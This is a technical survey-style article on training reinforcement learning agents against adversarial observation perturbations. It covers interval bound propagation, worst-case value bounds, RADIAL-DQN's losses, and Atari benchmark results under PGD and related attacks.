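# Training reinforcement learning agents on certified lower bounds of value and return

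## What is bounded: observations, Q-values, losses and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Training on certified lower bounds aims to produce an agent that still performs well when its observations are slightly wrong. These errors can come from noisy sensors or from an attacker who alters a camera image too slightly for a person to notice, and they can make a good agent fail. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a standard agent that won every test game of Pong by the maximum 21 points. When an attacker could shift each pixel by 1/255 of its brightness range, the same agent lost every game by 21 points.

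One defence is to train the agent under attack, but it may still fail against a stronger attacker than the one it trained with. Bound-based training instead computes, at each update, a limit that the agent's value, loss or return cannot cross under any observation error of the allowed size, and then adjusts the agent to improve that limit. Methods differ in which of these quantities they bound, and a guarantee about one often does not carry over to the others.

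### States, actions and values

A reinforcement learning task proceeds in steps. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, for example the joint positions and speeds of a simulated robot. The agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, and the environment moves to state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. The agent's policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one run of the task) or a rollout (a run of some chosen length, often in simulation).

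Learning algorithms usually count later rewards for less. They multiply a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies just below 1. The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted reward of taking it in a state and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\;\middle|\;s_t=s,\;a_t=a\right]$$

The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average Q-value of the actions the policy would take in $s$. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$ measures how much better action $a$ is than that average.

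DQN (deep Q-network) suits tasks with a small number of actions. A neural network takes the state and outputs one estimated Q-value per action, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. Training minimizes the squared difference $\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right)^2$ to bring the estimate for one state close to the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state $s'$.

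PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a policy network directly and also handles continuous actions such as motor torques. Its loss for one action is $-\min(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\eta,1+\eta)A)$, where $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. Minimising this loss makes actions with positive advantage $A$ more likely and other actions less likely. The clipping removes the incentive to move $\rho$ further than $\eta$ from 1 in a single update. For either algorithm, the nominal loss is the loss on clean observations.

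### Wrong observations, unchanged states

An observation perturbation replaces the true state $s$ with some $\hat s$ from a set $B_\epsilon(s)$ before the agent acts. In most experiments the set is a box, so every coordinate of $\hat s$ lies within $\epsilon$ of the same coordinate of $s$. The agent chooses its action from $\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)$, but the next state still depends on $s$. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route by GPS. An error in the reading doesn't move the car, but it can produce a route that leads into a wall. Work on changed friction or mass, or on a second player who pushes the robot, addresses a different problem because the environment itself changes.

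The size of $\epsilon$ means little without its units. For Atari games, researchers scale pixels to run from 0 to 1 and use radii such as 1/255 or 3/255. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator with standard robot-control tasks, the radius applies to normalised state variables and is often larger, for instance 0.075 on the one-legged Hopper. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, allow a separate radius for each coordinate, since positions and joint torques differ in scale and measurement error. The limit usually applies to each step separately. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, instead limit the combined size of all perturbations in an episode, so the same $\epsilon$ in two papers can describe quite different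 attackers.

### Interval bound propagation

A certified bound has to hold for all of the infinitely many observations in the box. Computing the exact output limits of a neural network with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, is NP-complete, so it is impractical for large networks. Training methods therefore use limits that are guaranteed to contain every possible output but may be wider than necessary. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the way to get such limits with the least computation. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) developed IBP into a practical training method for image classifiers.

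IBP pushes a box of inputs through the network one layer at a time. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$, an input box with centre $\mu$ and radius $r$ becomes a box with

$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute value of each weight. The output limits are $\mu'-r'$ and $\mu'+r'$. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so limits $[l,u]$ simply become $[\max(0,l),\max(0,u)]$. The whole calculation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

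A network small enough to check by hand shows how this works and where it goes wrong. The network takes a single number $x$ and estimates Q-values for two actions:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(1.05-x)$$
$$Q(\text{left})=h_1+h_2,\qquad Q(\text{right})=0.9-2h_2$$

At the clean observation $x=1$, $Q(\text{left})$ is 1.05 and $Q(\text{right})$ is 0.8, so the agent goes left. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the input box has centre 1 and radius 0.1. Before the ReLU, the first hidden unit has centre 1 and radius $2\times0.1=0.2$, so its interval is $[0.8,1.2]$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The second has centre 0.05 and radius 0.1, so its interval is $[-0.05,0.15]$, which the ReLU cuts to $[0,0.15]$. The last layer combines the two intervals.

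| Quantity | IBP interval | True range |
|---|---|---|
| Q(left) | [0.8, 1.35] | [0.95, 1.2] |
| Q(right) | [0.6, 0.9] | [0.6, 0.9] |
| Q(left) − Q(right) | [−0.1, 0.75] | [0.2, 0.35] |

Left has a Q-value at least 0.2 higher than right everywhere in the box, so no perturbation can make the agent go right. IBP cannot show this because its intervals for the two actions overlap between 0.8 and 0.9. Its lower bound of 0.8 on $Q(\text{left})$ combines $h_1=0.8$, which happens only at $x=0.9$, with $h_2=0$, which happens only from $x=1.05$ upwards, and no single observation gives both.

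The error arises because IBP computes bounds as if each hidden unit could take its worst value independently of the others, and it accumulates from layer to layer. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) describe a two-layer classifier in which a score difference must stay below zero. The true maximum of that difference is −0.3, but its IBP upper bound is 0.6. They measure tightness as the width of the smallest correct interval divided by the width of the IBP interval. For the left action above, tightness is 0.25/0.55, or about 0.45. They prove that, for untrained networks made only of linear layers, tightness falls polynomially with network width and exponentially with depth.

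Tighter methods exist, but they take more computation. Everett and colleagues enclose each uncertain ReLU between two sloping lines, which preserves some information about how the hidden units depend on the input. For a unit with limits $l<0<u$, both lines have slope $u/(u-l)$, which is 0.75 for $h_2$. Applied to the difference $Q(\text{left})-Q(\text{right})=h_1+3h_2-0.9$, these lines give a lower limit of 0.1875, which proves that the agent always goes left.

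Yet in classifier training the cruder method, IBP, has usually produced better networks. Gowal and colleagues found that a network trained on IBP limits adapts until those limits become fairly tight, provided that training starts with $\epsilon=0$ and raises it slowly. On images of handwritten digits at $\epsilon=0.1$, they reduced the verified error rate, the share of test images without a proof of correct classification, from the previous best of 3.67% to 2.23%. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, repeat a common explanation, that tighter relaxations do worse because they make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimise. However, Mao and colleagues show that IBP is exact only for networks whose weights satisfy strict sign conditions, so training towards tight limits restricts what the network can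 represent and lowers its accuracy on clean inputs.

The same propagation works for outputs other than class scores. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025), for example, applies it to the Q-values of an agent that counters radio jamming.

### Four quantities called a lower bound

The example bounds the lowest output of a Q-network for one observation, $\min_{\hat s\in B_\epsilon(s)}Q(\hat s,a)$. Here Q is the network's estimate, so if it is wrong, the bound still holds for the network's output but may not hold for the reward. Everett and colleagues' method, CARRL, uses such bounds only after training. It leaves the network unchanged and, at each step, picks the action with the highest certified lower bound.

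Output limits can also be used to bound the worst loss of one update. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) constructs an upper bound on the nominal loss at any perturbed observation within the radius. Because training minimises losses, this upper bound plays the same role as a lower bound on performance. It applies to a batch of experience that the agent gathered with clean observations, so it does not cover the other states an attacked agent would have visited.

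The worst-attack value is the expected discounted reward of a fixed policy when an optimal attacker perturbs every observation, now and at all later steps. Zhang and colleagues proved that it satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B_\epsilon(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\right]$$

and that applying the right-hand side repeatedly, from any starting guess, converges to the answer. The perturbed observation $\hat s$ enters only through the policy. The reward $R$ and the next state depend on the true state $s$. Because the attacker can influence the outcome only by changing the action, the minimum can also run over the reachable action set, the actions that some allowed perturbation could make the policy choose.

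The return of a rollout is the most concrete of the four quantities. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) gives a two-step example. The state starts at 1, and each observation may be off by up to 0.5. The policy's action equals the observed state, the reward is the state plus the action, and the next state is the same sum plus zero-mean noise. The first action therefore lies in $[0.5,1.5]$ and the first reward in $[1.5,2.5]$. Ignoring the noise, the next state also lies in $[1.5,2.5]$, so the second observation lies in $[1,3]$ and the second reward in $[2.5,5.5]$. The expected return is therefore between 4 and 8, compared with 6 without an attacker. The lower limit is exact in this example because an attacker can reach it by subtracting 0.5 from both observations. The calculation propagates intervals through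 the environment as well as the policy, so it needs a model of how the environment responds.

### Why a safe step does not make a safe episode

A policy can have a high certified Q-value at every observation and still have a very low worst-attack value. The ordinary Q-value assumes that the agent acts on correct observations from the next step onwards, whereas the worst-attack value assumes that the attack continues at every step. Suppose a robot at A can step onto a ledge B for no reward. At B, moving left earns 1, moving right earns −1, and either move ends the episode. If the policy moves left at B and $\gamma=0.9$, the Q-value of stepping onto the ledge is 0.9. If the network outputs 0.9 for this step at every observation within $\epsilon$ of A, the certified lower bound at A is also 0.9, which is tight. But if a single observation within $\epsilon$ of B makes the policy move right, the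 worst-attack value of the step is −0.9.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) object in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* that bounds on each step's Q-values ignore how attacks change later states, so an action that appears safe now can lead to an extremely vulnerable state. A better network would not fix this. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a grid world in which the agent used an exact table of values instead of a neural network, and the attacker could only report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one. The agent reached its target when it was not attacked, but under attack it repeatedly walked into a trap and never reached the target.

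The second mismatch concerns which states the minimum covers. At run time the true state is unknown, so it is sensible for CARRL to minimize over every state that could have produced the observation. During training the true state $s$ is known, so the network's output at $\hat s$ is an estimate for a state that the environment is not in. What matters then is the effect, in $s$, of the action the agent chooses when it observes $\hat s$.

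A guarantee about single steps can sometimes extend to whole episodes. If no allowed perturbation changes the policy's action in any state the agent can reach, the attacked agent behaves exactly like the unattacked one and loses no value. Zhang and colleagues proved a graded version in 2020, in which the loss of value is at most a constant times the change in action probabilities that a perturbation can cause. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the constant to $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. For $\gamma=0.99$ this is $20{,}000\,R_{\max}$. Two discounted returns can differ by at most $200\,R_{\max}$, so the theorem adds information only when the average change in action probabilities (their total variation distance) is below 0.01.

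The theorem is still a good reason to keep actions stable, and it led to two methods that later papers use as baselines. SA-DQN adds a penalty when an allowed perturbation could bring another action's Q-value close to or above that of the action the agent prefers on the clean observation. SA-PPO penalises the largest change a perturbation can make to the policy's action distribution.

### Attacks used as tests

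An attack approaches the worst case from the other side. Whatever reward an agent keeps under one attack, a better attack might take away, so test results give upper limits on the worst-attack value and certificates give lower ones. Five attacks recur in the experiments:

- PGD (projected gradient descent) changes the observation in small gradient steps that steer the agent away from its preferred action, and moves the result back inside the radius after each step.
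- MAD (maximal action difference, also MaxDiff) searches for the allowed observation at which the policy's action distribution differs most from the clean one.
- Robust Sarsa learns fresh Q-values for the finished policy, with a term that keeps them stable under small changes of action, and then searches for the observation that provokes the action with the lowest Q-value.
- SA-RL trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, with the agent's reward, sign reversed, as the attacker's own.
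- PA-AD divides the work between a learned "director", which picks the direction in which to push the policy's action probabilities, and an "actor", which computes the perturbation that pushes them furthest that way.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), which introduced PA-AD, describes attacks that treat each step separately as "myopic". Such attacks may stop the agent from taking its best action now, whereas a planning attacker can lead it towards a trap several steps away. The difference showed in 2021 tests by Zhang and colleagues on two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. Robust Sarsa left the agents with less than a tenth of their normal reward, while the learned attacker made them run in the wrong direction and collect large negative rewards. SA-RL has to output a perturbation with as many dimensions as the observation, which becomes impractical for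 images, while the director in PA-AD works in the much smaller space of action probabilities.

Surviving even these attacks does not prove that an agent is robust. A learned attacker may never find the strongest attack, as Liang and colleagues point out, and the measured reward then overstates the worst-case reward. PGD can likewise miss the strongest attack on a single input. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that a classifier still read correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starts. Exhaustive search found a perturbation of the same size that made the classifier read it as a two.

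### What a certificate covers

A certificate for a Q-network typically proves that, for one observation and every perturbation within $\epsilon$, the preferred action stays the same or its Q-value stays above some number. It does not prove that the action is good. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make this point about classifiers, arguing that a wrong output can also be certified and that a certificate does not show whether an attacker has already altered the input. A policy that ignored its observations would pass every test of stability. The proof also covers only the stated perturbations. When $\epsilon$ limits the change to each pixel, the proof does not cover a slight rotation of a camera image, which can change many pixels by far more than $\epsilon$.

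Training on bounds does not certify the agent's later behaviour. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common term "certified defense" because the training cannot provide certificates for data it has not used. Someone who wants a guarantee in operation has to compute it again for each new observation, and the computation may fail even for an agent that tests well. In their 2020 experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained one version of SA-DQN with PGD instead of certified bounds. It still won Pong by 21 points under attack, but they could not certify any of its actions.

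Certificates for whole episodes require further assumptions. Yang and colleagues' certificates depend on a learned model of the environment, which can be wrong, so they hold only with high probability. Li and colleagues' return bounds apply to a smoothed policy, which acts on observations with added Gaussian noise, and not to the same network without the noise.

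## RADIAL-DQN: keeping the Q-value ranges of actions apart

If one action has the highest Q-value at every observation in the box, no perturbation can change what the agent does at that step. RADIAL-DQN (the name comes from "robust adversarial loss") trains the Q-network towards this condition. Oikarinen and colleagues keep ordinary DQN training and add one term:

$$L=\kappa\,L_{\text{nominal}}+(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{adv}}(\epsilon)$$

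The adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ depends on the IBP bounds on the Q-values for radius $\epsilon$. The weight $\kappa$ on the nominal loss was 0.8 for the Atari agents, so the nominal loss dominated. Oikarinen and colleagues tried two adversarial losses, and the one with the stronger guarantee performed worse.

### A strict upper bound on the DQN loss

Suppose the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, received $r$ and arrived in $s'$. DQN moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

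$$B=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{target}}(s',a'),$$

where $Q_{\text{target}}$ is an older copy of the network. Training refreshes this copy only every 2,000 steps, so that the target doesn't shift with each update. Write $\underline Q$ and $\overline Q$ for the IBP limits of a Q-value. A perturbed observation can put $Q(s,a)$ anywhere between its limits, and the squared distance to $B$ is always largest at one of the two ends. This gives the loss

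$$\max\left\{(B-\underline Q(s,a))^2,\,(B-\overline Q(s,a))^2\right\}+\sum_{y\neq a}\max\left\{(Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,y))^2,\,(Q(s,y)-\overline Q(s,y))^2\right\}$$

The first part alone is an upper bound on the DQN loss at any observation in the box. The sum covers the actions the agent did not take. Those actions have no reward and therefore no target, so the loss pulls their limits towards their clean Q-values instead. At $\epsilon=0$ the limits equal the Q-values and only the nominal loss remains.

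In the example network from the previous section, the clean Q-values are 1.05 for left and 0.8 for right, with IBP intervals [0.8, 1.35] and [0.6, 0.9]. Suppose the agent went left and the target was 1. The nominal loss is $0.05^2=0.0025$. The first part of the adversarial loss is $0.35^2=0.1225$, and the action "right" adds $0.2^2=0.04$. The true range of Q(left) ends at 1.2, so a real perturbation could raise the DQN loss to at most 0.04.

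Loose intervals are one weakness of this loss. Another is that it penalises harmless changes. If a perturbation raised both Q-values by the same amount, the agent would still go left, but the strict bound would grow.

### The weighted overlap

The second loss, which Oikarinen and colleagues adopted for their main DQN results, considers only whether another action could overtake the one the agent took:

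$$L_{\text{adv}}=\sum_{y}Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\cdot\max\left(0,\;\overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)+\eta\right)$$

$$Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)=\max\left(0,\;Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\right),\qquad \eta=0.5\,Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)$$

Training averages this over a batch of experience. The overlap term, which is the factor with the limits, is positive when the upper limit of $y$ comes within $\eta$ of the lower limit of $a$, and zero when the two ranges are far enough apart.

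$Q_{\text{diff}}$ weights the overlap by how far the agent's clean value estimate for $y$ falls below its estimate for $a$. Overlap between two actions of nearly equal value therefore adds little to the loss. The weight is zero for every action with a higher estimate than $a$, so when $a$ is a poor action tried during exploration, the loss does not penalize its overlap with higher-valued actions.

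The margin $\eta$ grows with the gap between the actions. Rearranging the overlap term shows that it vanishes when

$$\left[Q(s,a)-\underline Q(s,a)\right]+\left[\overline Q(s,y)-Q(s,y)\right]\le 0.5\,Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)$$

The penalty applies only when the amount the better action's Q-value could fall, plus the amount the worse action's could rise, exceeds half of the clean gap. SA-DQN has a similar penalty with a fixed margin of 1, which is a problem when the clean gap is smaller than 1.

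For the example network, $Q_{\text{diff}}=1.05-0.8=0.25$ and $\eta=0.125$. The overlap term is $0.9-0.8+0.125=0.225$, and the loss is $0.25\times0.225\approx0.056$. With the exact ranges instead of the IBP ones, the overlap term would be $0.9-0.95+0.125=0.075$ and the loss about 0.019. The margin $\eta$ keeps this loss positive even though no perturbation can change the action.

Training treats $Q_{\text{diff}}$ as a constant, so no gradient passes through it. In the example, with the limits held at 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is $Q_{\text{diff}}\,(0.1+0.5\,Q_{\text{diff}})$, which falls to zero as $Q_{\text{diff}}$ does. If gradients could pass through $Q_{\text{diff}}$, the network could lower its loss by giving left and right equal Q-values, and it would lose the information it needs to choose between them. With $Q_{\text{diff}}$ fixed, the network can reduce the loss only by raising the lower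 limit of left or lowering the upper limit of right. It can do this by narrowing the two ranges or by moving them apart, but moving them apart conflicts with the nominal loss, which ties the Q-values to their targets.

The Atari agents are "dueling" networks, which split into two branches after the shared image layers. One branch outputs a single number $V(s)$ for the state, the other outputs an advantage for each action, and a Q-value is the sum of the two. Oikarinen and colleagues compute limits only for the advantage branch, because $V(s)$ is the same for all actions and doesn't affect their ranking. If a perturbation could move $V$ by 0.5 in either direction, limits on the full Q-values would add 0.5 to the upper limit of one action and subtract 0.5 from the lower limit of another. This would add 1.0 to the overlap between their ranges, even though a change in $V$ shifts both Q-values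 equally. Because the limits leave out $V$, they can be used only to compare actions, not to bound how low a full Q-value can go.

### The Q-value remains an ordinary one

Neither adversarial loss changes the target $B$, which is the reward plus the best Q-value at the next state, computed on the correct observation of that state. The network therefore still estimates what an undisturbed agent would earn.

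In the previous section's ledge example, the target for stepping onto the ledge therefore stays at 0.9, even if a small observation error there would make the robot move the wrong way. RADIAL-DQN can still help, because it also trains on experience from the ledge. If the ranges for left and right separate there, the error no longer changes the move, so 0.9 is also the correct value under attack. But where the ranges can't separate, for example because two very similar images require opposite moves, the target doesn't teach the robot to stay off the ledge.

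### The Atari results of 2021

Oikarinen and colleagues tested DQN agents on four Atari games. They started with the standard agents that Zhang and colleagues had released, which had trained for 6 million steps, so that any difference from SA-DQN would come from the robust training. They then trained these agents with RADIAL for another 4.5 million steps, raising $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1/255 over the first 4 million. The agents saw greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels and chose an action every fourth frame. Oikarinen and colleagues chose the hyperparameters on Pong and kept them for the other games, except for the rate of random exploration in RoadRunner.

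In the tests, PGD attacked each agent at radii of 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255. The table gives mean rewards over 20 games, first without an attack and then at 5/255.

| Game | Standard DQN | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN, overlap | RADIAL-DQN, strict bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / −20.85 | 21.0 / −19.75 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 9.9 / 1.1 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0 | 30.0 / 27.65 | 33.2 / 29.1 | 21.75 / 21.75 |
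| BankHeist | 1,325.5 / 0 | 1,237.6 / 1,130 | 1,349.5 / 1,182.5 | 1,318.5 / 1,063.5 |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 / 0 | 45,870 / 3,350 | 44,495 / 23,820 | 40,815 / 0 |

At the time, these were the best scores under attack for a DQN agent on these games, and the overlap loss achieved them with little or no drop in natural reward. The largest lead over SA-DQN was on RoadRunner, 23,820 against 3,350. That lead appeared only at radii beyond those that either agent's bounds covered during training. At 1/255 the two agents were nearly level, with 44,445 for RADIAL-DQN and 44,300 for SA-DQN. At 3/255 they scored 39,560 and 20,170.

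The strict bound did worse than the overlap on all four games, in two ways. On RoadRunner it failed to protect the agent, whose reward fell to 4,240 at a radius of 1/255 and to zero at 3/255. An upper bound on the loss is valid however large it is, but it protects the agent only if training brings it down. On Freeway the agent became stable but mediocre. It scored 21.75 at every radius, and the bounds certified all its actions at 1/255. The agent may hardly use the picture, which would explain the identical scores, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

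One trained agent played all 20 games, so the variation in reward from game to game doesn't show how much the result would change if someone repeated the training. Later experiments suggest that repeating the training can change the result a great deal.

### How large the margin should be

Oikarinen and colleagues chose the factor 0.5 in $\eta$ as a first guess and did not tune it, though they later tested other values on two games. If the margin is $c\cdot Q_{\text{diff}}$, the two ranges can together cover up to a share $1-c$ of the clean gap without adding to the loss. At $c=1$ they can cover none of it, so the loss can reach zero only if the Q-values do not move at all. The team's experiments with $c=0$ did not produce the robustness they wanted.

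| Loss | BankHeist, no attack | BankHeist, 5/255 | RoadRunner, no attack | RoadRunner, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.25 | 1,347.5 | 1,113.5 | 20,385 | 11,220 |
| c = 0.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,182.5 | 44,495 | 23,820 |
| c = 0.75 | 896 | 896 | 4,870 | 4,870 |
| Symmetric, c = 0.5 | 1,325 | 1,305 | 34,905 | 21,385 |

At $c=0.75$ the RoadRunner agent's score collapsed to 4,870, with or without an attack. Oikarinen and colleagues think the requirement was too strict and that the agent fell back on a simple policy, as the strict-bound agent may have done on Freeway.

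With $c=0.25$, the natural reward on RoadRunner fell by more than half. This is harder to explain, because a smaller margin is easier to satisfy and should reduce natural reward less. Chance differences between training runs may account for part of the drop. Either way, the method is sensitive to $c$ on RoadRunner, and a user with a new task can't assume that 0.5 will work well.

The last row tests a change that a reviewer suggested. In the ordinary overlap loss, if the action taken, $a$, has the lowest Q-value, every $Q_{\text{diff}}$ is zero and the network learns nothing about robustness from that step. The symmetric loss adds a mirrored term for actions with higher Q-values than $a$, which pushes their lower limits above the upper limit of $a$. This improved results on BankHeist at 5/255 but lowered the scores on RoadRunner. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that the stricter separation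 makes it harder for the network to correct an incorrect ranking of actions.

### Worst-case reward without an attack

PGD scores depend on how good the attack is. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also used the Q-value limits to estimate the worst reward directly. For each observation, the limits give a set that contains every action a perturbation could cause:

$$\Gamma(s)=\left\{i:\ \overline Q(s,i)\ge\max_j\underline Q(s,j)\right\}$$

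An action outside $\Gamma$ always has a lower Q-value than some other action, so no perturbation within the radius can make the agent choose it. $\Gamma$ may be larger than the true reachable action set. In the example network, $\Gamma$ contains both actions, although the agent always goes left.

The absolute worst-case reward is the lowest total reward found by searching the whole tree of possible paths. From the starting state, the procedure tries every action in $\Gamma$, records the reward and the next state, and repeats this from each of those states. If the environment is deterministic, no attack within the radius can push the reward below this total. But the tree can be too large to search, since two possible actions at each step give about $10^{24}$ paths after 80 steps.

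Greedy worst-case reward follows a single path through the tree, along which the agent always takes the action in $\Gamma$ with the lowest Q-value. This takes little more computation than playing the game once, but the result is no longer a guarantee. Q-values are only the network's estimates, and an action with a higher Q-value can lead to a worse outcome later, as in the ledge example. The result can also be too pessimistic, because $\Gamma$ may include actions that no perturbation can cause.

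To see how much this matters, Oikarinen and colleagues computed both the greedy and the absolute number for the first 80 steps of Freeway, a game in which a chicken scores a point each time it crosses a road. For a range of radii, they measured the share of 20 runs in which the agent scored within those steps. The greedy result closely matched the absolute one. This is encouraging, but the test was easy, because the short horizon and single point gave an attacker little room to set up a larger loss later.

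Greedy worst-case reward differed sharply between agents that performed similarly under PGD. On RoadRunner at 1/255, RADIAL-DQN's greedy worst-case reward was 45,770, similar to its natural reward. SA-DQN's was zero, although it earned 44,300 under PGD. The zero could mean that a much stronger attack exists, or only that SA-DQN's intervals are wide.

A higher action certification rate, the share of steps at which the bounds prove that the action can't change, doesn't guarantee a higher worst-case reward. On Pong, the bounds certified 95% of the strict-bound agent's actions and only 89.4% of the overlap agent's. Yet the strict-bound agent had a greedy worst-case reward of 2.45, and the overlap agent had the maximum of 21. This can happen because a few changed actions at critical moments can decide a game, while many changes at other moments can be harmless.

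*Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) uses the tree search to check whether any path leads to an unsafe state, such as a crash, instead of to find the lowest reward. The agent combines a network that predicts the true state from an image with a Q-network that acts on the prediction. Bounds on the first network's output give a range of predicted states, and bounds on the Q-values over that range give a set of possible actions. Repeating the search for a list of radii gives a lower bound on the largest error the agent can tolerate without entering an unsafe state. Like absolute worst-case reward, the method needs a deterministic environment and a simulator that can try out each action.

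### Stronger attacks and larger radii

Within a year, stronger attacks had lowered the 2021 scores. Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, retested the released agents with 30 steps of PGD instead of 10. They also added three attacks that each take one large gradient step from a random starting point. Two of these attacks try 1,000 starting points for each observation. For each agent, they reported the lowest reward under any of the four attacks.

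At 5/255, RADIAL-DQN now scored 7,195 on RoadRunner instead of 23,820, and 581.5 on BankHeist instead of 1,182.5. On Pong, the longer PGD attack alone lowered its score from a perfect 21 to −17.7. SA-DQN's score hardly changed on BankHeist, at 1,126, which put it ahead of RADIAL-DQN, but on RoadRunner it fell to 985 and stayed behind. Unlike learned attackers such as SA-RL, none of the four attacks plans ahead, so even these lower scores may overstate the worst-case reward.

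Wu and Vorobeychik then used a curriculum to train at larger radii. IBP intervals widen with $\epsilon$, and at some point the intervals of nearly all actions overlap and the loss gives little useful guidance. The curriculum is a sequence of training phases, each of which raises $\epsilon$ by 1/255 and starts from the best agent so far. Training is erratic, so the method can repeat a phase several times and keep only the best result. Some versions also skip radii that the current agent already withstands.

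The curriculum works with the overlap loss, but Wu and Vorobeychik also tried it with concrete perturbations in place of interval limits. For each state they search for

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_a \mathrm{softmax}\left(Q_{\text{actor}}(s+\delta)\right)_a\,Q_{\text{target}}(s,a)$$

Here $Q_{\text{actor}}$, the network in training, determines the action from the perturbed observation, and $Q_{\text{target}}$ gives the value of that action in the true state $s$. The perturbation therefore steers the agent towards an action with a low value in $s$, whereas ordinary PGD only steers it away from the action it would otherwise choose and may end at one that is almost as good. The Q-values at the perturbed observation then replace the IBP bounds in the strict-bound loss. Since a single perturbation need not be the worst one, this gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss,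 while IBP gives an upper bound.

The table compares the original RADIAL-DQN with two versions of the curriculum. The curriculum scores come from the median agent of three, and every score is the lowest under the four attacks.

| Game and radius | RADIAL-DQN | Curriculum, overlap loss | Curriculum, concrete perturbations with skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 10/255 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pong, 25/255 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.9 |
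| Freeway, 15/255 | 13.4 | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| BankHeist, 10/255 | 0 | 1,223.5 | 664.0 |
| BankHeist, 15/255 | 0 | 228.5 | 586.5 |

The overlap loss can work at radii well beyond 1/255 if the radius grows slowly enough. On BankHeist at 10/255, it beat training on concrete perturbations by a wide margin. On Freeway it still worked at 20/255, the largest radius tested, where it scored 21.2 against 20.8 for concrete perturbations with skipping. It failed at the largest radii on Pong and BankHeist, where the best results came from methods that trained at least partly without the bound. The best method on BankHeist, which scored 961.5 at 15/255, started with the overlap loss and switched to concrete perturbations when progress stopped.

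Repeating phases mattered a lot. When Wu and Vorobeychik ran the overlap curriculum on Pong without repeating phases, their three agents scored 21.0, −20.6 and −21.0 at 10/255. With up to three attempts per phase, two of three agents scored 21.0 and the third still lost every game by 21 points. A comparison based on one trained agent per method, like the one from 2021, can easily come out differently when repeated. The gains also require much more training. Without skipping, the Pong agents with concrete perturbations went through 66 training runs, each as long as the entire RADIAL phase of the original method.

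A high score under PGD is particularly weak evidence of robustness for agents trained with the overlap curriculum. At 25/255, 30-step PGD had no effect on one such Pong agent, which won every game by 21 points, but attacks that tried many random starting points made it lose every game by 21. Wu and Vorobeychik found that the gradients of such agents were almost zero nearly everywhere. PGD uses the gradient to find a damaging perturbation, so it can fail where the gradient is close to zero, even when damaging perturbations exist. The gradients may be this small because the overlap loss favors Q-values that barely change around each training observation.

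### Separating Q-values in a radio receiver

Researchers have also used ranges of Q-values outside games. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* describes a simulated radio link with three jammers. Three small Q-networks choose the channel, the transmission power and the modulation scheme. They rely on measurements of the jammers' power, which may be off by up to 10 watts per jammer.

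The training loss resembles RADIAL's overlap, with some simplifications. It takes the action that is best on the true measurements and lists every "misleading" action whose upper limit exceeds the lower limit of the best one. The penalty is the sum of these overlaps, with no margin and no weighting by $Q_{\text{diff}}$. A compression function in the output layer also pulls each Q-value towards the centre $c$ of its interval:

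$$g(Q)=c+(Q-c)\,e^{-\psi|Q-c|}$$

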